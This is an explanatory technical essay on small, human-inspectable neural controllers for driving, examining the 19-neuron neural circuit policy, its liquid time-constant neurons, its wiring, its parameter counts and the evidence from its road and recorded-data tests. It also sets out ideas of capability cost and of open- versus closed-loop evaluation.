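# Controllers small enough for people to inspect, and what the smallness costs

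## What an inspectable controller is and how its cost is measured

A controller is the rule or network that turns a machine's sensor readings into actions, such as a steering angle for a car. Learned controllers for driving often contain millions of adjustable numbers, far more than anyone can follow. An inspectable controller is small and simple enough that a person can trace how its inputs lead to its outputs, and so predict its behaviour. Some researchers want such controllers in safety-critical machines, and claim that a few dozen artificial neurons can match a far larger network and still be readable by a person. The best-known version of this claim comes from *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, a 2020 paper by Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues, which reports that a network with 19 control neurons steered a car and generalised better than much larger systems.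 *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, a 2018 paper by Lechner and two co-authors, had already reported that small worm-inspired controllers performed as well as deep networks.

### The control loop

A car's camera records the road, the controller outputs a steering angle, the car moves, and the next image is different because the car moved. This cycle is the control loop. If x is the state of the car and its surroundings at step t, and u is the action, then

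x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

Here f stands for the physics and π for the controller, which researchers also call a policy. A real controller gets only sensor readings of x. Training sets the adjustable numbers inside π, which are called its parameters. A recurrent network also carries an internal state from one moment to the next, so its action depends on earlier readings as well as the current one.

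Two training methods matter here. In imitation learning, engineers record an expert driver and adjust the controller's parameters until its actions come close to the expert's, usually by minimising the average squared difference between the two. In reinforcement learning, which doesn't require an expert, the controller acts and receives a numerical reward for each outcome, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to raise the total reward.

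### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the controller on recorded data and compares its output with what the expert did. The output doesn't affect which image comes next. In a closed-loop test, the controller steers the vehicle. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls the closed-loop test the more faithful measure of driving, but safety mostly limits it to simulation, whereas the open-loop test needs few resources and no simulator. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that open-loop scores make little sense for reinforcement learning, because a controller trained that way may drive safely without driving like a human.

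Open-loop error, which is measured on recorded data, can rank controllers poorly. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 driving models and measured both their open-loop error and their driving in a simulator. Among the better half of the models, squared steering error on ordinary forward-camera recordings had a correlation of only 0.39 (in absolute value) with the share of trips completed in an unfamiliar town. Two of the models had similar open-loop error, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

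One reason is that small errors of the same average size can make a car wobble around the correct path if they fall randomly to left and right, but take it off the road if they all fall to the left. Another is that after any mistake the car is somewhere the expert never drove, so the recordings contain no example of what to do next. Side cameras show the road as a car that has strayed would see it, and when Codevilla and colleagues added these views to the test recordings, the correlation rose to 0.77.

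Errors can also compound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that on some tasks, including well-behaved ones, any smooth, deterministic, memoryless imitator makes errors when acting that exceed the best achievable error on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. These conditions don't depend on parameter count. A huge network can meet them, while a tiny recurrent network does not because it carries a state, though that doesn't guarantee it will drive well. The problem goes away if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough.

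Later studies mostly confirm the gap. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 model variants on longer simulated routes. The two open-loop measures that had done best in 2018, with correlations of about 0.65, had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with a broader driving score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no significant relation between plain distance error and closed-loop score across seven published systems. The system with the lowest error had the second-worst driving score. Newer open-loop scores that count collisions, lane departures and progress did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But one very cautious system fell from third place to fifth when slow driving was penalized.

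The open-loop test is therefore useful for screening controllers, but passing it does not reliably show that a controller will work well in closed loop. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), two open-loop checks each approved 6 of 12 updates to a driving planner. Every approved update scored lower than the original planner in closed loop, though the drop was statistically detectable for only three.

Open-loop error and the share of trips completed can favor different network sizes. Codevilla and colleagues compared a shallow network with 4 convolutional (image-processing) layers to a deep one with 12. In the town used for training, the shallow network had less than half the deep network's open-loop error, yet it completed 68% of its trips while the deep one completed 76%. Each evaluation had 25 trips, so the difference is only two trips, which is weak evidence about depth. But someone who looked only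 at open-loop error would have confidently chosen the shallow network.

### Three meanings of "auditable"

Take a steering rule with two parameters:

steering = −(0.5 × offset + 1.0 × heading error),

where the offset is the distance from the lane's centre in metres and the heading error is an angle in radians. It is auditable in three ways. A person can predict its output: an offset of 0.4 and a heading error of 0.1 give −0.3. A person can say what each part does, since one number sets the correction for position and the other the correction for direction. And a property can be proved: if the offset stays within 1 metre and the heading error within 0.2 radians, the steering command never exceeds 0.7 in either direction.

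A larger controller can have some of these properties without the others. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gave the first two their usual names, simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Proof comes from formal verification, which does not require anyone to understand the network.

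A recurrent network can have one of the first two without the other. Someone might know roughly what each of its neurons responds to and still be unable to predict the next output, because that output depends on an internal state built up over every earlier step. Lipton noted that decomposability also requires the inputs to mean something. A camera-based controller usually gets its inputs from a perception front end, the layers that reduce pixels to a few features, and nothing ensures that those features correspond to anything a person would name. Lipton also doubted that any family of models is inherently readable, since a compact neural network can be clearer than a deep decision tree.

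In MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, Hasani, one of the developers of the 19-neuron network, made a claim of the second kind. He said that the role of every cell in any driving decision can be identified. Even if this is true, a person might not be able to predict the steering, and the network might not be safe.

There is no standard way to measure how well people can inspect a controller. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed participants, using multiple-choice questions about a formula's output (simulatability) and questions about its behaviour as one variable moved through a range (decomposability). *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) replaces human raters with measurements of a controller's running time and memory use. These measurements are cheap and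 repeatable, but a controller can run quickly and use little memory and still be incomprehensible to people.

### Rudin's argument

The standard argument for building a readable controller, rather than building a large network and explaining it afterwards, comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. An after-the-fact explanation is a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Rudin also criticized saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced an output. They show which parts of an image a network uses,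 but not how it uses them.

Rudin argued that people mostly assume, rather than show, that readable models perform worse. A widely circulated chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, but it was not based on data and its axes had no units. In one of Rudin's examples, a three-rule model using age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that takes more than 130 factors. In another, on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find and fix errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did.

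These are good examples, but they involve one-off predictions from tables of meaningful quantities, whereas steering a car involves a camera and a control loop. Rudin held that some forms of interpretability can be built into image models without losing accuracy, which is a weaker claim than saying that the models can be tiny. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) saw no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but wrote that there is "almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", above all for extremely small models. An inspectable controller is readable because it is extremely small, so Rudin's argument supports the goal of the small-controller programme but gives little support to the idea that its method works without losing accuracy.

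Rudin also proposed two rules for regulators. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes uses wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Applying either rule requires measuring how much worse, if at all, the interpretable model performs.

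### Capability cost

That number is the capability cost. For a given task, a given score and a size limit k, define

C(k) = (best score of any controller) − (best score of any controller of size at most k).

C(k) is never negative, because every controller allowed under the limit is also allowed without it. It never rises as k grows, because raising the limit never excludes a controller. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) used this subset argument for classifiers in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, and it applies to any score.

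Nobody can observe C(k) directly, since it refers to the best possible controllers and experiments contain only the ones somebody managed to train. Call the distance between a trained controller and the best one of its class its shortfall. Then

observed gap = C(k) + shortfall of the small controller − shortfall of the large one.

Suppose the best possible controller would score 95 and the best small one 90, so that C(k) is 5. If the trained large network reaches 85 and the trained small one 88, the small one wins by 3 points although the true cost is 5. When a small network beats a large one, the large one has fallen well short of what its class allows, perhaps because it overfitted a modest dataset, so the result doesn't show that smallness has no cost. The small network still performs better for an engineer with that dataset, but Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis suggests that its advantage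 should fade as data accumulate, because more data reduces overfitting but doesn't remove the limit on size.

The small controller's shortfall can also overstate the effect of the size limit, because a small model that fits the data well may exist but be very hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic of a short formula that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn in its short form, although a longer, less readable version is easy to learn. Rudin noted that in practice, when a small model does badly, it is hard to tell whether the size limit or the training algorithm is the cause.

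Several other things get mixed into the observed gap:

- **Training choices.** Codevilla and colleagues changed only the error measure used in training, from squared to absolute error, and trips completed in the unfamiliar town went from 20% to 52%. Going from the shallow network to the deep one moved the same figure from 12% to 24%.
- **Tuning.** *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* states that its training settings came from trials on the recorded dataset, without an exhaustive search. Better settings might have helped any of the networks compared, and recorded data are a weak guide to driving anyway.
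- **Inputs.** If one controller gets clean measurements of lane position and another gets raw pixels, the comparison is about perception as much as size.
- **The unit of size.** Nineteen neurons is the size of the steering part alone; with the perception front end, the system has 75,000 parameters.

The choice of score also matters. In the 2018 driving experiments, the fraction of the route covered and the distance between infractions had a correlation of only 0.44, so a size limit could lower one slightly and the other a lot.

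### What counts as a replication

People who ask whether the 19-neuron result has held up may mean one of three things. Re-running the original experiment with the same code, data and test can catch bugs, lucky runs and mistakes in the analysis. Repeating the method on new data means training the same kind of network on other roads or for other tasks. A failure there would show only that the first result does not extend to those roads or tasks, not that it was wrong. Testing the general idea means asking whether small controllers of any design, including plain linear rules and decision trees, can match large ones. This question bears most directly on C(k), and the answer could be yes even if the worm-inspired wiring contributes nothing.

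For the first kind, the developers published a reference implementation and the data from their active driving tests, and Lechner provides the full 193-gigabyte dataset on request. An outside group can use these to retrain the networks and repeat the open-loop comparison, but it would also need a car to repeat the closed-loop test as the developers ran it.

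## How the 19-neuron steering network works

The steering system consists of a perception front end, which turns each camera image into 32 numbers, and a controller of 19 artificial neurons, which turns those numbers into a steering command. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), describes both parts in detail, and the published paper draws on it.

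### From camera frame to steering angle

The camera supplies 30 frames a second. Software scales each frame to 200 by 78 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 46,800 numbers, and evens out its brightness and contrast. The frame then passes through five convolutional layers, which have 24, 36, 48, 64 and 8 filters. Each filter is 3 or 5 pixels wide and slides across the layer's input to produce a map of where its pattern occurs. The first three layers move their filters two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the width and height of the maps at each layer. The last layer produces eight small maps, and the network takes four different weighted sums of each one, which gives 32 features.

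The features enter the controller through 32 sensory neurons, which only pass them on and don't count towards the 19. The signal then goes through 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron. All 19 carry their state over from one frame to the next.

The motor neuron's output stands for the curvature of the path the car should follow, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. A fixed formula converts this into an angle of the steering wheel:

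steering angle = K × arctan(L × curvature).

K is the ratio between the turn of the steering wheel and the turn of the tyres, and L is the distance between the axles. A bend with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 0.02 per metre. If K is 15 and L is 2.7 metres, the steering wheel turns by 0.81 radians, about 46 degrees. Hasani trained the network on curvature because a human driver's steering angle also depends on speed, tyre slip and the road surface.

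Imitation learning sets the parameters of both parts together. The training error is the squared difference in curvature, with bends weighted more heavily because most of the recordings show straight road. Each training example is 16 consecutive frames, about half a second. Hasani considers a short memory an advantage because a driver keeping to a lane doesn't need to recall the road from more than a few seconds ago, and a network with a long memory may learn accidental patterns in the recordings.

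### The liquid time-constant neuron

The 19 neurons are liquid time-constant (LTC) neurons. Their equation comes from a standard model of a nerve cell as an electrical circuit, and Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, derive it in a few steps. The cell's membrane stores charge like a capacitor, so the currents flowing through it determine how fast its voltage changes:

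C × dx_i/dt = leak current + synaptic currents.

By Ohm's law, each current is a conductance (the inverse of a resistance) times a voltage difference. The leak current is g(e − x_i), which pulls the voltage x_i back towards a resting value e. A chemical synapse, the more complicated of the two main kinds, works through channels in the receiving cell. These open when the sending cell releases neurotransmitter, so the synapse's conductance depends on the signal. With the capacitance C set to 1, the full equation is

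dx_i/dt = g(e − x_i) + Σ_j g_ji S(a_ji y_j + b_ji)(e_ji − x_i).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x_i is the state (voltage) of the receiving neuron i.
- g and e are its leak conductance and its resting voltage.
- y_j is the signal from sender j, which is either another neuron's state or one of the 32 features.
- S is the sigmoid function, S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It stands for the probability that the channels are open.
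- a_ji and b_ji set how sharply the channels respond and at what signal level.
- g_ji is the synapse's conductance when all its channels are open.
- e_ji is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls neuron i. A high value makes the synapse excitatory and a low value makes it inhibitory.

Collecting the terms that contain x_i gives a simpler form:

dx_i/dt = −G(x_i − x\*), with G = g + Σ_j g_ji S(a_ji y_j + b_ji).

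Here x\* is the average of e and all the e_ji, each weighted by its current conductance. The state moves towards this target at a rate set by G. If the signals stay constant, the remaining distance shrinks to about 37% of its starting value in one time constant, 1/G. Since G contains the sigmoid terms, a change in the input alters the neuron's speed as well as its target, which is what "liquid" refers to. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) adapts the mechanism to a different kind of network and also writes the inverse time constant as a fixed term plus one that varies with the state and the input.

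The speed is limited because S always lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the time constant between 1/(g + Σ_j g_ji) and 1/g. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020) proves this bound. The state is also limited, because x\* is an average and can't leave the range of the voltages that go into it. The standard recurrent networks in Hasani's comparison had no such limit, so Hasani clipped their states to between −5 and 5 to stop them growing indefinitely during a drive.

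Take a neuron with g = 1 and e = 0 that has a single synapse, with g_ji = 2, a_ji = 4, b_ji = −2 and e_ji = 1. Its behaviour depends on the incoming signal as follows:

| Signal y | Channels open, S | Total conductance, G | Time constant, 1/G | Target, x\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.24 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.76 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Suppose the state is 0.2 and the signal is 0.5. The rate of change is 1 × (0 − 0.2) + 2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6. The simplest way to advance the equation by a time step Δ = 0.1 is to add 0.1 × 0.6, which gives 0.26. The steering network uses a slightly different rule, known as a semi-implicit Euler step:

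new x_i = (x_i/Δ + g e + Σ_j g_ji S e_ji) / (1/Δ + G) = (2 + 0 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.25.

The exact answer is 0.254, so both rules are close here. At a high conductance such as G = 30, however, the simple rule would multiply the distance to the target by −2 at every step, so the state would swing further away each time. The semi-implicit rule would multiply the distance by ¼. The network takes a fixed six semi-implicit steps per camera frame so that the calculation always finishes in time for the car to act on it. If the signal stays at 0.5, six steps take the example neuron from 0.2 to 0.40.

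### Two relatives: the CT-RNN and the CfC

An electrical synapse is simpler. It joins two cells directly and carries a current g_ji(y_j − x_i), which draws the receiving neuron towards the sender's own value. Its conductance is constant. If the example neuron had an electrical synapse of conductance 1 instead of its chemical one, its time constant would be 0.5 for every signal. Farsang and colleagues show that a network of electrical synapses, once its conductances and inputs saturate as they do in real neurons, becomes the classic continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN):

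dx_i/dt = −k_i x_i + T(g + Σ_j h_ji y_j) e.

T is the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function with values between −1 and 1, and each synapse has a single weight, h_ji. The rate k_i depends only on the trained parameters, so a CT-RNN neuron reacts at the same speed on a straight road and in a bend.

A chemical synapse has four adjustable numbers (g_ji, a_ji, b_ji and e_ji), while an electrical one has only its weight, so 19 LTC neurons have far more parameters than 19 conventional ones. Lemmel and Grosu (2022), in *On the Benefits of Biophysical Synapses*, present this as an advantage. They count 4,192 parameters in 32 fully connected LTC neurons, and a conventional CT-RNN needs 64 neurons to reach about the same number. They believe that the number of neurons and synapses is the main limit on people's understanding, so putting more parameters in each synapse should make a network of given ability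 easier to follow. Their experiments measured prediction error, not whether people understood the networks. They also point out that each LTC neuron is a linear regression on its inputs, with weights that depend on the current state. This is true but weak evidence of readability, because almost any smooth rule can be written this way if its weights may change from moment to moment.

The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), which Hasani, Lechner and colleagues introduced in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, does away with the equation solver. When its inputs are constant, a single LTC neuron has an exact solution:

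x(t) = x\* + (x(0) − x\*) exp(−G t).

This is where the 0.254 above came from. In a working network the inputs keep changing and the neurons affect one another, so the formula no longer holds exactly. The CfC keeps its general shape, a blend of two values whose proportions depend on the elapsed time, and leaves the rest to training:

x(t) = S(−f t) × p + (1 − S(−f t)) × q.

Here f, p and q are the outputs of small neural networks that take in the current state and input. Evaluating the equation once gives the state at any later time, with no intermediate steps. According to *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026), this reduces the computation to about that of an LSTM, the standard recurrent network. But the equation no longer contains the conductances and resting voltages, so a CfC neuron no longer corresponds to a circuit that someone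 could draw.

### From the worm's reflex to wiring rules

The wiring is based on a circuit in *C. elegans*, a soil worm with 302 neurons. If someone taps its dish, the worm moves forward or backward. The circuit behind this tap-withdrawal reflex has four types of touch neuron, two for the front of the body and two for the back. They pass the signal through interneurons to two competing command neurons, AVB and AVA. The worm moves forward if AVB is more active and backward if AVA is.

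In 2018 Lechner and two co-authors kept the wiring of this circuit and retrained the strengths of its connections for other tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. The pole's angle went to one pair of touch neurons, the first for positive values and the second for negative ones, and the cart's position went to the other pair. The "forward" motor neuron pushed the cart right and the "backward" one pushed it left. They trained the circuit by random search, repeatedly changing all the parameters slightly, running the task, and keeping the change if the result improved.

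The circuit's four touch neurons work in pairs, so it can take only two measurements as input. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) added a layer that reduced a simulated running robot's 17 measurements to two numbers. To test whether the worm's wiring mattered, they also compared it with ten randomly wired circuits that had the same 11 neurons and 28 synapses. On the pole-balancing task, the random circuits earned an average reward of 138, against 866 for the worm's circuit. On the running robot, the averages were 1,743 and 2,891. The worm's wiring had the higher average on all three tasks they tried, although the results varied widely, partly because some training runs failed outright, and ten circuits is a small sample.

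The random circuits followed only one of the worm's rules, that nothing connects into a sensory neuron, so the worm's advantage could come from its layered layout or from its particular connections. A calculation in Hasani's thesis supports the layout explanation. It compares circuits by maximum flow, the amount of signal that could pass from sensors to motors if every connection had a limited capacity. The worm's circuit had about 15% more flow than randomly wired circuits with the fewest constraints, but only about 1% more than random circuits that followed all its layout rules. This is only suggestive, because maximum flow doesn't measure control performance.

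In *Designing worm-inspired neural networks for interpretable robotic control*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2019) then moved from copying circuits to designing new ones inspired by the worm's nervous system. The thesis describes one such network, which parks a robot and has 39 neurons and 49 trainable parameters. Engineers built it from small sub-circuits with chosen functions, so they knew what each neuron was for before training began.

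The 19-neuron network is a neural circuit policy (NCP), and a short procedure generates its wiring:

1. Create four layers: sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons.
2. Connect each sensory neuron to a fixed number of interneurons, chosen at random, and each interneuron to a fixed number of command neurons.
3. If a neuron in the receiving layer still has no input, give it as many random inputs as the average for its layer.
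4. Add a fixed number of connections between randomly chosen command neurons.
5. Connect each motor neuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen command neurons.

Each connection starts as excitatory or inhibitory at random, with equal probability. The worm supplied the layout but none of the individual connections, and Hasani states in his thesis that the wiring does not come directly from a natural circuit. The names can obscure this change. In the 2018 papers, a "neuronal circuit policy" was a retrained worm circuit. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) renamed those circuits "ordinary neural circuits" in *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner*, and "neural circuit policy" now refers to the designed kind. The change matters for inspection because nobody assigns jobs to an NCP's individual neurons in advance, as the engineers did for the parking robot. Anyone who wants to know what a neuron does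 must work it out after training.

### How much there is to inspect

Counting only neurons makes the controller look simpler than it is. The following counts leave out the front end:

| Source | Controller | Neurons | Synapses | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasani | NCP with LTC neurons | 19 | 253 | 1,065 |
| Hasani | LSTM | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 |
| Farsang and colleagues | NCP with LTC neurons | 19 | 444 | 1,833 |
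| Farsang and colleagues | NCP with CT-RNN neurons | 19 | 444 | 482 |

Connecting all 32 features and all 19 neurons to every neuron would take 19 × (19 + 32) = 969 synapses. The NCP in the first row has 253, about a quarter of that. This is still a lot to follow by hand, because one steering command takes six solver steps, or up to 1,518 sigmoid calculations, and the car needs 30 commands a second.

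The two LTC controllers in the table come from different set-ups. Farsang and colleagues trained theirs on other data for a simulator. It also has 19 neurons but 191 more synapses, probably because it has more input features. Their fully connected 19-neuron version has 1,577 synapses, which equals 19 × (19 + 64) and so implies 64 features instead of 32. If each of the 32 extra features connects to six interneurons, that adds 192 synapses, one more than the actual difference. Each synapse has four parameters and each neuron has three (leak conductance, resting voltage and capacitance), so their controller with 444 synapses has 4 × 444 + 3 × 19 = 1,833 parameters.

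The front end, rather than either controller, holds most of the system's parameters. Hasani's thesis lists 79,420 parameters for the front end of the 2020 system, which makes 80,485 with the controller. The 75,000 mentioned earlier is the total Lechner gave in the university's announcement, as Aigner (2020) reports in *Better Deep Learning*. Both totals fit the same list of layers, depending on whether the filters may extend past the edges of the image. If they may, the front end has exactly 79,420 parameters. If not, the maps are smaller and the whole system has 74,917. On either count, the 19 neurons account for less than 2% of the parameters.

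Hasani's LSTM controller has 23 times as many parameters as the NCP, but both use the same front end, so the complete NCP system is only about 23% smaller than the complete LSTM system. The difference is larger with a purely convolutional network of 5.07 million parameters, about 63 times as many as the complete NCP system has.

Hasani describes what individual neurons in the controller do. For the front end, the thesis offers saliency maps, and the developers do not claim to be able to interpret its filters one by one. If the front end turned a shadow's edge into the same features as the road's edge, the controller would respond correctly to those features, but the car would still steer wrongly. Someone who traced all 253 synapses would find nothing wrong unless they also knew what the 32 features represented.

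## The developers' tests on roads and with drones

The developers tested their small networks in a car in 2020, on a simulated drone in 2021 and on a real drone in 2023. Hasani, Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus co-wrote all three studies. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* describes the car test, and Hasani's thesis gives most of the exact figures for it.

### Recorded driving

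For the open-loop test, the developers recorded drives around Boston on highways, local roads and residential streets, in dry, wet and snowy weather. Hasani gives the length of the recordings as about five hours in one passage and 94 minutes in another. The developers cut out lane changes, crossings and congestion, so only lane-keeping remained. They then split the recordings into ten equal parts and trained each kind of network ten times, leaving out a different part each time and measuring the squared error on that part.

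They compared fifteen networks in this way. The table lists eight of them, with the average error over the ten trainings and, for the held-out parts, the standard deviation:

| Network | Training error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 neurons | 0.19 | 3.17 ± 3.85 |
| NCP, 19 neurons | 0.43 | 3.22 ± 3.92 |
| LSTM, 19 neurons | 0.16 | 3.38 ± 4.48 |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons | 0.23 | 3.43 ± 4.55 |
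| CT-RNN, 19 neurons | 0.44 | 3.62 ± 4.35 |
| CNN | 1.41 | 4.28 ± 4.63 |
| NCP, fully connected | 2.41 | 5.18 ± 4.19 |
| NCP, randomly wired | 2.12 | 5.19 ± 5.43 |

The CNN is a purely convolutional network. It has no memory, so it steers from the current frame alone. The larger LSTM did best, as the published paper's extended data also show. The NCP came second of the fifteen, 0.05 behind, but errors varied so much between parts of the recordings that this gap is effectively a tie.

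The table also contains the study's most direct evidence on size, because it includes two kinds of network at both 64 and 19 neurons. Shrinking the network raised held-out error by 0.21 for the LSTM and 0.19 for the CT-RNN, or about 6% in each case. These differences are also well within the noise. On this dataset, any increase in error from having few neurons was too small to detect, both for ordinary recurrent networks and for the worm-inspired one.

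The fully connected NCP has the same 19 neurons but every possible synapse. Training could in principle set the extra synapses to zero and recover the sparse network, so the full network's best achievable training error can't be higher than the sparse network's. Its actual training error was more than five times as high, with a standard deviation of 3.44, so some of the ten training runs probably went badly wrong. The sparse wiring seems to have made these neurons easier to train. That is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show what larger networks could do if trained well.

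### The car on the test track

For the closed-loop test, the developers fitted a Toyota Prius with a forward-facing camera, an onboard computer and electronic steering, and drove it on a private track with no lane markings and narrower roads than public ones. None of the networks trained on the Boston recordings, including the NCP, drove well there. So the developers recorded another 94 minutes of human driving on the track, trained new copies of the networks on three quarters of it, and kept the rest for validation, checking the error during training to decide when to stop.

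The car drove on the track where the developers had collected its training data, although the paper claims "superior generalizability" and Hasani concludes that the NCP can steer a car in previously unseen environments. When the developers tried to move networks from one set of roads to another, all the networks failed.

Four networks drove the car: the NCP, an LSTM and a CT-RNN with 64 neurons each, and the CNN, which has 1,100 neurons after its convolutional layers. The CT-RNN's controller has 6,273 parameters, about six times as many as the NCP's. On the validation recordings from the track, the LSTM again did best, with an error of 3.70, followed by the CT-RNN at 4.62, the NCP at 5.09 and the CNN at 6.44.

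Each network drove five laps in normal conditions and two laps at each of three levels of added image noise. The developers brought the car to 4.47 metres per second (16 km/h) and then let the network steer. Whenever the car left the road, they steered it back by hand and counted a crash. They made the noise by adding random numbers to every pixel, with a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At the highest level, the standard deviation was 0.55, so a typical pixel was off by about half the range from black to white. All the networks received the same noise pattern.

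Hasani reports that the NCP was much better than the other three at staying on the road as the noise increased. The thesis shows the crash counts only in a chart without printed values. It also describes two incidents at the highest noise level in which the LSTM and the CNN left the road, while the NCP and the CT-RNN did not. Two incidents are very little evidence, but they suggest that part of the NCP's resilience may come from a feature it shares with the CT-RNN. Both use neurons whose state moves gradually towards a target, which smooths out rapid changes in the input.

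The road test can't show whether size made the difference, because the 19-neuron versions of the LSTM and the CT-RNN never drove the car. The NCP also differed from the other networks in its type of neuron, wiring and training. The other networks each used one learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the parameters. The NCP used two, because the developers had noticed that it did better that way. The learning rate for its front end was one-twentieth of the others', and that alone might have made its features less sensitive to noise. The developers did not search such settings exhaustively. They also chose by hand which saved version of each network would drive, weighing low validation error against shorter training.

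Each network also drove only six noisy laps in total, all with a single trained copy. A second copy of the LSTM, trained from different random starting values, might have crashed more or less often, and the experiment did not measure how much copies vary.

### The developers' case for testing under noise

The developers don't count the LSTM's lower error on recorded data against the NCP. Hasani writes that networks that performed exceptionally well on recordings failed to steer the car safely in real tests, and that recurrent networks are especially vulnerable because their decisions depend heavily on earlier inputs. On this view, recordings serve only to select networks to test on the road. In the extended data, the LSTM likewise did best on the recordings but drove badly when the developers disturbed its images.

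The developers chose to test with noise because real cameras suffer from brief disturbances. A network that steers from a single frame will react to each one, while a recurrent network can compare the frame with earlier ones and partly ignore the disturbance. Hasani had seen this in the robot-parking network, where noise faded as it passed from the sensory neurons to the motor neurons. The robot still parked reasonably well when the noise was as large as the output signal. He attributes this to the neurons' capacitance, which acts as a filter.

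This argument is right that open-loop error is a poor guide to driving, but it doesn't show that pixel noise is the best replacement. Independent noise largely cancels out when a network averages over several frames, so the test favours any network that does this. Low sun, a wet road or an unfamiliar kind of kerb lasts for many frames and doesn't cancel out. A network may also do badly because it has never seen noisy images, which is easy to fix by adding noise to its training images. The developers added artificial shadows to the car's training images, but Hasani describes no added noise. Crashes on unfamiliar roads would have been a better measure than either open-loop error or performance under noise.

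### Looking inside the network

The developers offered several kinds of evidence that people can understand the NCP. The first was saliency maps, which they made with VisualBackProp. This method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer. Starting from the last layer, it enlarges the average to the size of the layer before, multiplies the two, and repeats this with the product until it reaches the first layer. Bright areas show where the filters responded strongly at every layer.

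Hasani reports that the NCP's maps highlighted the road's horizon. The LSTM's maps mostly highlighted the roadsides and changed with the lighting, the CT-RNN's were inconsistent, and the CNN's highlighted the sides of the road and not the road itself. He treats the horizon as the correct thing to focus on. But in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), he says the NCP focuses on "the curbside and the horizon" and calls this highly desirable. He therefore counts attention to the roadside against the CNN in one account and in the NCP's favour in the other. Without a standard set in advance, it is easy to find a reason to approve of the maps of whichever network drove best.

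VisualBackProp also uses only the convolutional layers, so replacing the 19 trained neurons with random ones would not change the map for a given image. The maps can show that training with an NCP produced a different front end, but they are not evidence about how the 19 neurons steer.

The developers then measured how much noise changed each network's maps. For each of 200 frames, they compared the maps made with and without added noise, using a standard index of image similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. The NCP's maps changed least. This measurement is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which parts of an image should matter, although a map could stay stable while highlighting the wrong thing.

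The developers recorded the activity of every neuron in the controller during a drive and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the pattern of joint activity that accounts for the most variation, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first pattern accounted for 92% of the variation in the NCP, 83% in the CNN, 60% in the CT-RNN and 51% in the LSTM. In the NCP, this pattern separated bends from straight road, while the second followed finer corrections. The published paper plots 13 NCP neurons and 64 LSTM neurons against the steering output for a similar comparison.

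A high percentage means that most of the neurons rise and fall together, which makes a network easier to summarise but not necessarily readable. The CNN came second on this measure, yet few people would call a network with 1,100 neurons and five million parameters readable.

Another comparison measured how sharply each neuron's activity changed from one moment to the next, and the NCP's neurons were the smoothest. But the calculation in the thesis doesn't rescale the activity, so a network whose neurons have a wider range would look rougher even if it steered identically.

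The most direct evidence about individual neurons is a set of maps of the track, coloured by how active each neuron was at each point. Hasani describes five of them:

- The motor neuron's output follows the bends, and it reacts more slowly in turns than on straight road.
- One interneuron becomes active in left turns and also reacts faster there.
- Another interneuron becomes active in right turns.
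- One command neuron is active on straight road and switches off in left turns.
- Another command neuron stays at a low level and makes small corrections on straight road.

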